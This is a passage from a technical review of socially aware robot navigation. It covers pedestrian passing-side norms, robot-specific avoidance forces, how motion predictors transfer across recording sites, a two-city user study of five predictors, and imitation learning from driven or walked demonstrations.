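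People had a slight preference for passing on the right when the other person stood still and a much stronger one when both walked. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality* reports that 81% passed an oncoming person on the right, and describes the bias as social and absent with static obstacles. People may therefore be less consistent about which side they choose when a robot stops to let them pass.

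In the model by Moussaïd and colleagues, the small number that biases the passing side shifts the angle at which the model places the other person. The shift grows with relative speed. For two people approaching at a combined 2.6 metres per second, it is about 0.6 degrees, or 3 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres. Such a small shift matters only when the other person is almost exactly ahead, but both walkers have the same bias, and each one's first step makes the other's choice easier. With the same value, the model also reproduced the lopsided lanes that formed among 2,670 pedestrians in a Bordeaux shopping street. This shows that the bias carries over from a laboratory to a street in the same city, but not whether it holds elsewhere.

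Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, used laser tracks from three underground corridors in Osaka, Japan. People there kept to the left but overtook on the right, so faster walkers were nearer the middle. A simplified version of the Bordeaux method, which rotates the other person's apparent position, makes simulated walkers pass oncoming people on the left, as the real ones did, but wrongly makes them overtake on the left too, next to the wall.

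Zanlungo and colleagues therefore rotate the other person's velocity instead. The walker expects an oncoming person to drift to that person's own left, and moves left too. When overtaking, the walker expects the slower person to make room by moving left, and passes on the right. In the elliptical model, the mismatch with the observed pattern of positions and speeds was 0.070 without a side preference, 0.059 with rotated positions and 0.044 with rotated velocities. Rotating the velocity has no effect in the circular model, which does not use the other person's velocity.

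An engineer who moves such a robot from Osaka to Bordeaux can reverse the rotation so that the robot passes oncoming people on the right, but it will then also overtake on the left. The Bordeaux experiment involved only standing and oncoming people, so overtaking there would need to be measured separately. Zanlungo and colleagues called for a comparison between cultures.

### From people to robots

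All the forces so far describe how people react to other people, and there are good reasons to expect them to react differently to a robot. Two pedestrians each move partly out of the way because each expects the other to do the rest, but they may not expect that of a robot. They may also keep away from it because it is heavy, or approach it because it is new.

In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) gave the robot its own force. Using the JRDB recordings from Stanford, they fitted the force between people to tracks more than 3 metres from the robot. They then fitted the robot's A and B to tracks near it. A was 2 between people and 7.93 towards the robot, while B was similar, at 0.89 and 0.99 metres. With the 0.2 m/s² threshold used above, people start to avoid each other at a gap of about 2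 metres and the robot at 3.6 metres. For people near the robot, the average displacement error was 0.75 metres when the model treated the robot as another person and 0.59 metres when the robot had its own force.

The robot's force is probably too strong for the average passer-by, because it was fitted to the tracks of people who changed course near the robot. There were also few such people. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal and colleagues count only 28 tracks in JRDB that the robot influenced.

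Agrawal and colleagues recorded PeRoI to fill this gap, under three conditions: no robot (15,461 tracks), a stationary robot (2,948) and a moving robot (260). The stationary robots were a Toyota HSR (a wheeled robot with an arm), a Neobotix MPO700 (an industrial base) and a Unitree Go1 (a four-legged robot). Only the Go1 also moved, by remote control along a fixed path. They labelled each track near a robot by hand as avoidance, attraction or neutrality (hardly any change in path or speed). The neutral column below is the total minus the other two.

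| Robot | Avoidance | Attraction | Neutral | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, stationary | 27.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, stationary | 34.0% | 1.6% | 64.5% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, stationary | 26.4% | 7.8% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 26.1% | 8.0% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

More people avoided the industrial base than avoided the four-legged robot, and far fewer approached the base. A force fitted to data recorded with one robot may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same plaza.

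The evidence about movement is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a moving robot repels people more than a stationary one, but the shares for the Go1 are almost the same in both conditions. Their conclusion depends on a 17-centimetre difference in average distance and on only 260 tracks with a moving robot.

About two-thirds of people showed no clear reaction, but many of them had no need to make way on an open plaza and might have done so if they had. In a narrow corridor, the share who avoid the robot would probably be higher. The attraction figures may be too low, because PeRoI is missing the lingering and circling paths one would expect from somebody who stops to look at a robot.

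NeuRoSFM replaces the formulas of the social force model with five small neural networks, one each for the pull of the walker's goal and the effects of obstacles, other pedestrians, the robot and the walker's own group. It treats the robot as an ordinary obstacle for people who are neutral toward it and as a temporary goal for people who are attracted to it.

| Model | Error on ETH | Error on JRDB | Error on PeRoI |
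|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 0.616 m | 0.412 m | 1.118 m |
| With a repulsive robot force | 0.616 m | 0.336 m | 1.117 m |
| NeuRoSFM | 0.474 m | 0.217 m | 0.744 m |

On PeRoI, a simple repulsive force for the robot reduced the average displacement error by only a millimetre. NeuRoSFM cut it by a third, but it also did better on ETH, which has no robot. Much of the gain may therefore come from the learned forces between people and within groups. The networks have no A, B or λ to adjust, and none predicts whether a particular person will avoid the robot, ignore it or come over to look.

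## Training a motion predictor in one place and using it in another

The habits of a neural predictor's recording site show only in its forecasts, and the planner turns those forecasts into manners.

Suppose a person and a robot are heading for a point where their paths cross. The person is 3.9 metres from it and walks at 1.3 metres per second, so they will get there in 3.0 seconds. The robot needs 3.2 seconds to clear the point, so it should slow down and let the person pass. But suppose its predictor was trained on data from a place where people slow to 1.0 metre per second when something is about to cross in front of them. It then predicts that the person will arrive after 3.9 seconds, so the planner sends the robot through first. This works well where people do slow down, but with the same planner and weights, the robot cuts people off in places where they don't.

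Average displacement error (ADE) is a poor indicator of such mistakes. The table shows four forecasts for this person, who actually keeps walking at 1.3 metres per second. The robot goes first whenever the forecast arrival time is more than 3.2 seconds.

| Forecast walking speed | ADE over 4.8 seconds | Forecast arrival | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.78 m | 3.9 s | Goes first and cuts the person off |
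| 1.2 m/s | 0.26 m | 3.25 s | Goes first and cuts the person off |
| 1.3 m/s | 0 | 3.0 s | Lets the person pass |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.78 m | 2.4 s | Lets the person pass |

The forecast of 1.6 metres per second has three times the error of the 1.2 forecast, yet it makes the robot behave more courteously. ADE measures distance regardless of direction, while courtesy here depends on who arrives first. A planner that required a half-second margin would behave courteously with the 1.2 forecast but would still cut the person off with the 1.0 forecast.

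### ACME's test of five predictors

Marpally and colleagues measured how much accuracy predictors lose on recordings from new places. They trained five predictors, published between 2018 and 2025, on ETH and UCY, holding out one sequence at a time, and tested them on those datasets and on all of ACME. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of movement and produced 20 forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds. Only the lowest error among the 20 counted.

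| Predictor | ADE on ETH and UCY | ADE on ACME | ADE on ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 0.75 m |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 0.54 m |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 m | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 m | 0.31 m | 0.56 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 m | 0.31 m | 0.54 m |

All five predictors did worse on ACME. MoFlow beat AgentFormer on the older benchmark, ETH and UCY, but not on ACME, so progress on the older benchmark carried over only partly. Marpally and colleagues present the results as a sign that predictors trained on narrow data generalise poorly across cultures and regions. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the test does not show that differences in pedestrians' manners caused it.

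Many people in ACME are standing still, queuing for food or chatting, while nearly everyone in ETH and UCY is walking. Forecasts for people who stay put are almost always right. If the errors in those forecasts were exactly zero, MoFlow's two ACME figures would mean that about 43% of the test examples came from people standing still. The 0.31 metres therefore reflects how many people stood still as well as how predictably the others walked.

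Leaving out the standing people makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. The filter uses the speed in the part of the track given to the predictor, so a museum visitor who walks up to an exhibit and then stops there counts as moving, and such stops are hard to predict in any country.

Crowding also raises the predictor's error. People in a dense crowd, like those at ACME's Asian sites, have to change speed and direction more often, even if their manners are the same as anywhere else.

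Camera calibration also adds errors. If a site's conversion from pixels to metres makes distances 10% too long, someone walking at 1.3 metres per second appears to walk at 1.43, and forecast errors grow by about 10% too. Marpally and colleagues acknowledge that their marker-based conversion is inexact, and they dropped positions more than 25 metres from the marker along either axis. Calibration is unlikely to explain why MoFlow's error rose from 0.21 to 0.54 metres, but it could easily produce smaller differences between sites.

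The benchmark also has no results for the same predictors trained on part of ACME and tested on the rest, which would be the most useful comparison. If MoFlow still had an error of 0.5 metres in Singapore after training on Singapore tracks, people there would be hard to predict. If the error fell to 0.25 metres, the foreign training data would be the more likely cause of the original error. Results for each site would also help, because the published figures pool all the sites with overhead cameras.

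Scoring a predictor on the best of its 20 forecasts could hide that most of them have the person passing on the wrong side. Suppose 17 forecasts show a pedestrian passing to the left of an oncoming robot and three show them passing to the right, and the pedestrian goes right. One of the three will probably be close to the actual path, so the predictor scores well, but a robot that acts on the most likely forecast goes the wrong way.

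Differences in frame rate can also look like differences in behaviour. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 0.52 metres between frames at 2.5 frames per second, but only 0.13 metres at 10 frames per second. A model trained only at the slower rate would treat the 10-frame-per-second track as someone walking at about 0.3 metres per second. Marpally and colleagues avoided this by converting ACME's tracks to 2.5 positions per second, the rate the predictors were trained on.

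*OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) takes the frame rate as an extra input. On two datasets not used in its training, its errors were 70% and 74% lower than those of an earlier model that assumed a fixed rate. OmniTraj also has a new architecture and was trained on more datasets, so the frame-rate input does not account for the whole gain. A builder should still check the frame rate first, because a mismatch is much easier to correct than a model that predicts people will pass on the wrong side.

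### Choosing training data for a new site

An engineer with a few tracks from a new walkway would like to know which existing dataset resembles it most. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, for 552 pairs in all. They also trained a separate network to summarise the movement in each dataset, and measured how well one dataset's summaries cover another's. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for a perfect match and depends on direction, since a varied dataset can cover a narrow one better than the narrow one can cover it.

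The error was larger when the training data covered the test data less well, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly). The difference in average speed between the two datasets had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the error, so average speed alone indicates a good part of how badly data will transfer.

Most of the 24 datasets record road traffic. Only the five ETH and UCY sequences contain nothing but pedestrians, so 20 of the 552 pairs go from one purely pedestrian dataset to another. Much of the correlation may come from easy cases, such as a model trained on pedestrians that fails on a motorway.

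Among those five sequences, geographic distance is a poor predictor of how well one sequence covers another. When three road datasets were left out of the network's training, the three sequences from Cyprus covered the Zurich sequence called Hotel almost perfectly, with divergences of 0.37 to 0.42. The other Zurich sequence covered it much less well, with a divergence of 20.7. By this measure, a robot working at the Hotel site would do better with training data from Cyprus than with data from elsewhere in Zurich. The summaries mix speed, direction and interaction, so the result does not show that people at the Hotel site share the courtesy norms of people in Cyprus.

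The amount of data can matter more than where it comes from. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares driving predictors trained in Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California. The Stuttgart model predicted traffic better than the Sunnyvale model even in Sunnyvale, probably because there was more Stuttgart data. A model trained on data from both cities did best in each. An engineer comparing a local predictor with a foreign one should therefore train both on the same number of tracks, because otherwise the result may only show which site had more data.

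### Adapting a predictor with local tracks

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing model on tracks recorded in the new place. It works well with plenty of data, but with little data it can make predictions there worse. It can also make the model less accurate in the place where its original data was recorded. When Westny and colleagues fine-tuned models across 20 pairs of road datasets, the models generally lost more accuracy on the first dataset when the two datasets were less alike. A hospital that fine-tunes its robot for a new wing should therefore keep using the old version in the old wing.

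A newer approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it local examples along with each task. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025), in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, call their system TrajICL. It works in four steps:

1. It looks through earlier tracks from the same scene for people who were at a similar place and moved in a similar way.
2. It makes a first set of forecasts with those examples.
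3. It searches again, this time for tracks that also resemble the forecasts.
4. It makes the final forecasts with the new examples.

Fujii and colleagues trained their model, TrajICL, only on computer-generated pedestrians, so it has no recording site in the usual sense. On JRDB tracks in metres, local examples reduced its average displacement error from 0.15 to 0.13 metres, while full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.09. On JRDB tracks in image coordinates, with only a tenth of the local data, full fine-tuning raised the error 15% above that of the unadapted model, while local examples lowered it by about 1%.

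TrajICL may suit a builder who has filmed for only a few days, though it is unclear how much of the gain has to do with manners. Fujii and colleagues mostly show examples of people responding to layout by taking the stairs, going around trees and keeping to the pavement. Local tracks could also show which side people pass on, but only if the search finds head-on meetings. Tracks in which nobody met a robot cannot show how people respond to one.

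Some other methods try to make data from the old and new sites look alike to the model. *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN* (2026) lists several, including a network that learns features common to both sites, but notes that research on adapting pedestrian predictors remains limited. Removing differences makes sense when they come from camera noise, but the side on which people pass each other is a real difference between sites, and a model that keeps only the common features could lose it. After adaptation, a builder should check which side the forecasts take in head-on meetings.

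Simple rules sometimes transfer better than learned models. *TrajEvo* (2025) describes short prediction rules that a language model wrote and improved over many rounds, using the ETH and UCY recordings. On the Stanford Drone recordings, which were not used to develop the rules, the best ones were more accurate than neural predictors, including MoFlow. An engineer can also read such a rule and see whether it favours the left or the right.

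### Five predictors in Ann Arbor and Toulouse

All of these tests compare forecasts with recordings. In an experiment published in January 2026, Stratton and colleagues instead ran five predictors on working robots and asked the people nearby for their impressions.

Two participants at a time shared a 3.5 by 3.5 metre square with the robot. They built towers by carrying coloured blocks between small tables along the edge, while the robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. The layout made all three cross paths repeatedly. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. Each pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes, one with each predictor, in an order that varied between pairs. They filled in a questionnaire after each trial. Some sessions were lost to technical problems, leaving 80 people in the analysis,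 40 at each site.

The planner and its settings were the same throughout. The table gives the average error of each predictor.

| Predictor | What it forecasts | ADE, Ann Arbor | ADE, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Nothing; the robot ignores people | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
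| Human Scene Transformer (HST) | The likeliest paths, learned from the first Zara sequence | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot share the avoiding | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The constant-velocity model, which isn't trained on any data, was the most accurate at both places. All the errors are far larger than those on the ETH and UCY datasets, partly because they were measured on a single forecast instead of the best of 20, and partly because people carrying blocks around a small room turn often and sharply.

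These figures also depend on the robot's behaviour, because each predictor guided the robot while people reacted to it. If a bad forecast makes the robot block a table, people trying to reach that table will move less predictably.

CoHAN's error differed by 0.56 metres between the sites, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 metres for the others. It is designed on the assumption that people will do an equal share of the avoiding. Stratton and colleagues tested that assumption with their Responsibility score, which is positive when a person's or robot's movement helps prevent a predicted collision.

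| Site | People towards the robot | Robot towards people |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor | −0.041 | 0.032 |
| Toulouse | 0.024 | 0.183 |

At both sites, the robot did more to avoid collisions than the people did. In Ann Arbor, people on average moved slightly further into a predicted collision. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it to pick up or place a block, and the robot sometimes got stuck beside a table that somebody needed.

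Stratton and colleagues think this lack of cooperation is why CoHAN did badly in Ann Arbor. Unequal sharing cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between robot and people was larger in Toulouse (0.159, against 0.073 in Ann Arbor), where CoHAN predicted well. It may matter more that people in Toulouse at least moved in the direction CoHAN predicted, while people in Ann Arbor tended to do the opposite.

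The scores are hard to apply to a walkway. The participants had a task to finish, the robot kept stopping at the tables they needed, and it moved so slowly that waiting for it would have taken a long time. People who meet a delivery robot in a wide corridor have less reason to push past it.

In a pilot test, participants rated the robot more favourably when HST was trained on Zara than when it was trained on JRDB. JRDB had seemed the closer match, at least for Ann Arbor, because it was recorded on an American campus with a robot in the scene, while Zara was recorded on a street in Cyprus with no robot. Stratton and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that builders should test more than one training set with real people before choosing the one from the nearest country.

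### Lower error did not bring better impressions

Stratton and colleagues found no significant link between average displacement error (ADE) and people's discomfort, which suggests that ADE is a poor guide to courtesy. They also found no significant link between ADE and how demanding people found the task. When ADE was lower, people moved more smoothly but completed fewer steps of their task per second, and the combined rate for people and robot also fell. People's paths became more direct with lower ADE in Ann Arbor but less direct in Toulouse.

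The static forecast may explain part of this. It was the least accurate forecast in Toulouse and nearly the least accurate in Ann Arbor, and it made the robot move slowly and take indirect paths. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took longer paths. A robot with a poor predictor can therefore be easy to work beside because it keeps out of the way, though it gets less done.

Stratton and colleagues also grouped forecasts with nearly the same ADE and compared them. Within each group, errors in speed and directness varied widely, even where the ADE was low. They point out that a forecast that underestimates someone's speed can make the robot plan as if it had time to pass in front of them, as in the crossing example.

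A second laboratory experiment supports this result. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi et al., 2025) tested four predictors in one planner on a 20-kilogram robot. In 240 runs, the robot crossed a 5-by-9-metre room while one to three people walked to the opposite corners. With two or three people, the robot took the shortest and most direct trips when it used a predictor called JMID, even though JMID did not consistently have the lowest ADE.

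JMID was distinctive because it forecasts everyone's movement together. Ordinary best-of-20 scoring can take two people's paths from different forecasts, even if those paths would collide. Samavi and colleagues therefore also used a scene-level error, which requires all the paths to come from the same forecast. On ETH and UCY, AgentFormer had the lower ordinary error (0.23 metres against 0.28 for JMID), while JMID had the lower scene-level error (0.35 against 0.38). The scene-level error is more useful for a robot moving among several people.

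One run shows how a forecast can make a robot rude. A person veered slightly off their direct path, and a simple predictor forecast that they would keep going that way. The robot turned towards the person, into the space it expected to become free, and the person had to veer even further. JMID predicted that the person would return to their path, and the robot using it did not turn towards them.

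The robot using that simple predictor also spent the least time within 0.45 metres of anyone. Samavi and colleagues interpret this as people moving away from the robot, since people also strayed furthest from their direct paths when it used this predictor. If the test had measured only distance, this predictor would have ranked as the most considerate of the four.

A builder can add two checks to ADE without new recordings. The first is whether the forecast correctly predicts who will reach the crossing first when two paths cross. The second is whether it puts the oncoming person on the correct side when two people meet head-on. Both checks should use the single forecast that the robot would act on. Neither can show how people would react to a robot that acted on those forecasts.

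### What the questionnaires say

In May 2026, Stratton and colleagues released questionnaires from the experiment as part of Bi3. People rated on a nine-point scale how well six words described the robot: aggressive, awful, awkward, dangerous, scary and strange. Discomfort is the average of the six ratings. The table gives the mean discomfort for each predictor, followed by the standard deviation.

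| Predictor | Ann Arbor (17 people) | Toulouse (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 2.79 ± 1.07 | 3.12 ± 1.60 |
| Static | 2.73 ± 1.06 | 2.42 ± 1.49 |
| Constant velocity | 2.87 ± 1.14 | 2.35 ± 1.05 |
| HST, trained on Zara | 3.00 ± 1.38 | 2.28 ± 1.18 |
| CoHAN | 2.95 ± 1.50 | 3.20 ± 1.56 |

HST, the predictor trained on Zara, caused the most discomfort in Ann Arbor and the least in Toulouse, but there is too little data to conclude that its behavior suited the French and annoyed the Americans. All five Ann Arbor means lie within 0.27 points of each other, and the HST mean is only 0.05 above CoHAN's. With 17 people and a standard deviation of 1.38, the 95% interval for the HST mean runs from about 2.3 to 3.7, which covers all the other Ann Arbor means.

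Those intervals are a rough guide, because each person rated all five robots. Comparing the ratings each person gave would be more sensitive to differences between the robots, and anyone can do this with the released data.

The 17 are also self-selected, because participants in Ann Arbor could keep their answers out of the release, and half of those in the dataset did. If people who disliked the robot were more or less willing to share their answers, the means would be biased. The main study combined the two sites and found less discomfort with HST than with no prediction, whereas the 17 from Ann Arbor reported slightly more discomfort with HST.

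The Toulouse results are firmer. Discomfort was about 0.8 points higher with no prediction, and 0.9 points higher with CoHAN, than with HST. The choice of predictor seems to have mattered to people in Toulouse but made little difference to the 17 in Ann Arbor.

For HST, most of the gap between the sites comes from the ratings for "awkward" (5.12 in Ann Arbor, 3.25 in Toulouse) and "strange" (4.35 and 2.60). The ratings for "scary" were almost the same, at 1.88 in Ann Arbor and 1.98 in Toulouse. People in Ann Arbor seem to have found the robot more odd than frightening, perhaps because it kept getting stuck beside their tables.

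### A light robot and a heavy one

Differences between the robots could explain all of this without any difference in culture. The robot in Toulouse weighed 227 kilograms, compared with 24.5 for the one in Ann Arbor, and took up four times as much floor space.

People near a heavy robot have good reason to care how well it predicts their movements, because its mistakes are alarming. In Toulouse, where the robot was heavy, the rating for "dangerous" was 3.25 with CoHAN and 1.85 with HST. In Ann Arbor, where the robot was small, the ratings were nearly equal, at 2.24 and 2.35. If nobody is afraid of the small robot, better predictions can hardly make people feel safer, and a robot that hesitates may just get in their way. The difference between the cities could well come from the robots rather than the people.

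The robot's size may also help explain the Responsibility scores, as Stratton and colleagues suspect. People can easily reach around a narrow robot, but they usually have to wait for a wide one or walk around it. The two groups also differed in age. Half of the Ann Arbor participants were 18 to 22, compared with one of the 40 in Toulouse, where 11 were in their thirties.

The experiment could not have shown whether local training helps, whichever robots it used, because only one of the five predictors learned from recorded pedestrians, and those recordings were made in a place foreign to both groups.

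### A design that separates robot, people and training site

A clearer experiment would use both robots at both sites and at least two versions of one predictor, one trained on pedestrians in Ann Arbor and one on pedestrians in Toulouse. Both versions would need the same number of tracks, the same frame rate and the same processing. The recordings should also come from similar settings, since otherwise the experiment would compare a campus hall with a street. A constant-velocity model could serve as a reference because it needs no training data.

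Each participant would try every predictor with one of the robots, without knowing which predictor was in use. The groups at the two sites should be similar in age and experience with robots. The invented figures below show how to read the discomfort ratings for one robot.

| Predictor trained in | People in Ann Arbor | People in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Toulouse | 2.8 | 2.5 |

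The advantage of local training is

(2.8 − 2.4) + (2.9 − 2.5) = 0.8

The first bracket is how much more discomfort the foreign predictor causes in Ann Arbor, and the second is the same for Toulouse. The sum would not change if people in Toulouse gave every robot half a point less, or if one predictor were better everywhere. If the sum is clearly above zero with both robots, local training helps regardless of the robot. If it is above zero only with the heavy robot, people may care about local manners only when a mistake could hurt them.

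Shipping a 227-kilogram robot across the Atlantic is expensive, so a sensible first step would be to use the light robot at both sites. This would show whether people in Toulouse also reach around a small machine. If they do, the difference in Responsibility was probably due to the robot used.

Like the single-file walking experiments, this one would need several groups in each country to show an effect of culture. Researchers should also match the sites between countries, for example by choosing hospitals with corridors of the same width.

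## Learning from people who drive or walk the route

With imitation learning, a robot learns from demonstrations how to respond to people, so engineers do not have to set the planner's weights by hand.

### Copying movements and recovering costs

The simplest form is behaviour cloning. Each moment of a demonstration becomes a training example that pairs the sensor readings with what the demonstrator did, such as the forward speed and the turning speed. Training then adjusts a policy π to make

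average of |π(s) − a|²

as small as possible, where s is the situation and a the demonstrator's action. Nobody has to define politeness.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the costs that a demonstrator seems to minimise, and the robot plans with those. An early case is the work of Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model considers the paths of everyone in an encounter together, and gives each combination a cost:

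cost = θ₁ × time + θ₂ × acceleration² + θ₃ × speed² + θ₄ × closeness to people + θ₅ × closeness to obstacles

Each quantity is a total over the whole path, and closeness is one divided by the squared distance. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−cost), so a combination whose cost is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times less likely. To find the weights, the program compares the average of each quantity under the model with its average in the recordings. If the model's walkers come closer to each other than the real ones did, the program raises θ₄. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match.

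The model treats passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options with their own weights. If 70% of the recorded pairs passed on the right and the two options are otherwise equally good, the model learns a penalty for passing on the left that is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than for passing on the right. Kretzschmar and colleagues mention that the model can learn cultural preferences for one side, and an engineer could reverse this preference by changing the sign of a weight.

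One recording was an hour of four people walking around a laboratory, with newspaper articles to memorise as a distraction. The other was 12 minutes at the hotel entrance in the ETH dataset. Ten people judged whether animated encounters were real. They rated as real 79% of the real encounters, 68% of those from the learned model and 35% of those from a social force model.

In a simulated hallway, the learned model never had to stop, and its closest distance to the two pedestrians averaged 0.34 metres. A conventional planner needed a setting of 0.8 metres to keep a similar distance, and was then blocked 60% of the time. The comparison gives the learned model an advantage, because the pedestrians replayed paths on which they had already made way for a real person.

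The same method can learn from someone driving the robot in the building where it will work. However, it can attribute the driver's behaviour only to factors the engineer has listed, so it may treat a pause caused by video lag as a wish to leave more room.

Later work replaced the weighted sum with more flexible models. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo used a neural network to represent what pedestrians in a large public dataset seemed to value. The network can capture more complicated preferences, but it has no single weight for the passing side. In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) worked on learning efficiently from observed human paths, which would help a builder who has only a few local recordings.

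### Driving a robot and wearing its sensors

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, recorded four people, two of them authors, using a joystick to drive two robots, a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal, around the Austin campus. The drivers chose busy times, including two football game days near the stadium. They walked about two metres behind the robot and did not deliberately interact with the crowd.

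Karnan and colleagues trained a first policy on the Spot recordings with behaviour cloning. It used two seconds of laser scans and a route from a conventional planner to predict the driver's next 20 joystick commands and path over the next ten metres. On recordings not used in training, the largest gap between the policy's path and the driver's averaged 0.26, presumably in metres, compared with 1.25 for the conventional planner.

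Fourteen people then met the robot indoors, once while standing in its path and once while walking towards it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the learned policy 4.39 for how considerate it was and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for the conventional planner. This is good evidence that copying a driver works better than a planner with no courtesy terms. The participants probably also came from Austin, in which case the test could not show whether the policy suits other places. Karnan and colleagues warn that the data may contain regional habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left.

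Nguyen and colleagues collected the MuSoHu dataset without a robot, using demonstrators who wore a helmet with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones. There was no joystick to record, so software calculated walking and turning speeds from changes in position. On many routes, the demonstrators made one casual, one neutral and one rushed trip, each labeled as such in the dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a first policy on only ten trips and ran it on a car-like vehicle and a four-legged robot. Both avoided collisions, but no pedestrians rated them, so the trial provides little evidence about courtesy. Data from a helmet must also be used carefully, because the sensors sit higher than on most robots and bob with every step.

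### Two sets of manners in one recording

Every demonstration reflects the manners of both the bystanders and the operator, because bystanders influence which situations arise and the operator decides what the robot does in them. Where people step aside early, the operator seldom has to brake, so the robot gets few examples of braking. If the robot holds its course in a recording, the operator may have been pushy, or the other person may already have moved.

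Bystanders also react to whatever they see, which differs between the datasets.

| Recording | What bystanders met | How the operator controlled the movement |
|---|---|---|
| SCAND | A robot with its driver two metres behind | Joystick |
| MuSoHu | A person in a sensor helmet | Walking |
| ACME, Singapore and Spain | A robot with its driver as far away as was safe | Remote control |
| ACME, Japan | A person with a suitcase-shaped robot | Walking with the robot |

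Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much people's reactions change when an operator follows the robot. People may therefore give a robot that works alone more or less room than they gave the one in SCAND.

Robot operators drive differently even on the same road. Karnan and colleagues took 16 runs by two operators along one campus road, trained a network on 12 of them and tested it on the other four. From ten seconds of data, it identified the operator correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive. But the network also received laser scans, and with only four test runs, part of its accuracy may come from recognising a run by how busy the road was that day.

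### When the robot says "Excuse me"

In ACME's speech records, an effect of how the robot was operated could easily be mistaken for a difference between countries. In Singapore and Spain, remote drivers made the robot speak through a loudspeaker. In Japan, operators walking with the suitcase robot said "Excuse me" themselves and pressed a button on the handle to record it. The two groups collected similar amounts of data, 9.8 and 8.9 hours, but the remote drivers used speech far more often.

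Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the mode of operation. Bystanders respond to the person with the suitcase, who is used to moving through crowds and seldom has to ask for room. A remote driver has less control and speaks more. Because the setup also differed between the countries, nobody can use these records to compare how polite the countries are.

"Excuse me" also served different purposes. Remote drivers used it, along with "Please give way", to ask for room when people blocked the robot or it passed close to them. The operators in Japan said it when they thought they had disturbed someone, for example by making a person change course early or cutting between a visitor and an exhibit. Often nobody was close to the robot when they said it. A speech model trained on both kinds of record without labels to tell them apart might ask for room when nobody is in the way.

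The robot's height may matter too. Drivers in Singapore used "Attention, Robot Here" over a wider range of crowding than drivers in Spain. Marpally and colleagues find this consistent with the robots' sizes, since the one in Singapore was at most 40 centimetres tall and the one in Spain was 1.33 metres.

### Why averaging can make a robot look pushy

Squared error causes trouble when demonstrators handle the same situation in different ways. Suppose a robot meets people head-on. In half the demonstrations it moves 0.6 metres to the right, and in the other half 0.6 metres to the left. A policy that moves x metres to the right has an average squared error of

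0.5 × (x − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (x + 0.6)²

If half the demonstrators move 0.6 metres to the left to avoid a person and half move 0.6 metres to the right, the robot's mean squared error is 0.72 if it always moves right and 0.36, the minimum, if it goes straight ahead. A robot trained to minimise this error therefore heads straight for the person, although no demonstrator did.

If 70% of the demonstrations go 0.6 metres right and 30% go 0.6 metres left, the best value is their average, 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24 metres to the right. If the robot and the person are each half a metre wide, their centres must be at least 0.5 metres apart, so the person has to move the other 0.26 metres. The robot seems assertive to that person, even though every driver in the training data made way.

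Mixing data from different sites can have the same effect. If 90% of demonstrations pass on the right at one site and 90% pass on the left at another, a policy trained on data from only one site moves 0.48 metres to that site's usual side. Training on equal amounts of data from both makes the policy go straight.

The averaging affects only situations that the policy cannot tell apart. Once the oncoming person steps to one side, the sensor readings differ, and the policy can steer the robot to the other. The robot will therefore probably leave the other person to step aside first, which is a burden for someone with a walking frame.

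One remedy is a multi-modal output, which gives each option its own movement and probability, so that the robot carries out one option instead of the average. Kretzschmar and colleagues do this by planning separately for left and right, then following the most likely path on the more likely side. The robot then commits to a side, but if it was trained on mixed data from the two sites, it has no basis for choosing the local one. It needs an extra input for that, such as a label for the place or its passing side. The table shows what each policy would do in the example.

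| Training data | Squared error | Multi-modal output, choosing the likelier side |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites, no label | Straight ahead | 0.6 m to an arbitrary side |
| Both sites, labelled; used where people pass on the right | 0.48 m to the right | 0.6 m to the right |
| Both sites, labelled; used where people pass on the left | 0.48 m to the left | 0.6 m to the left |

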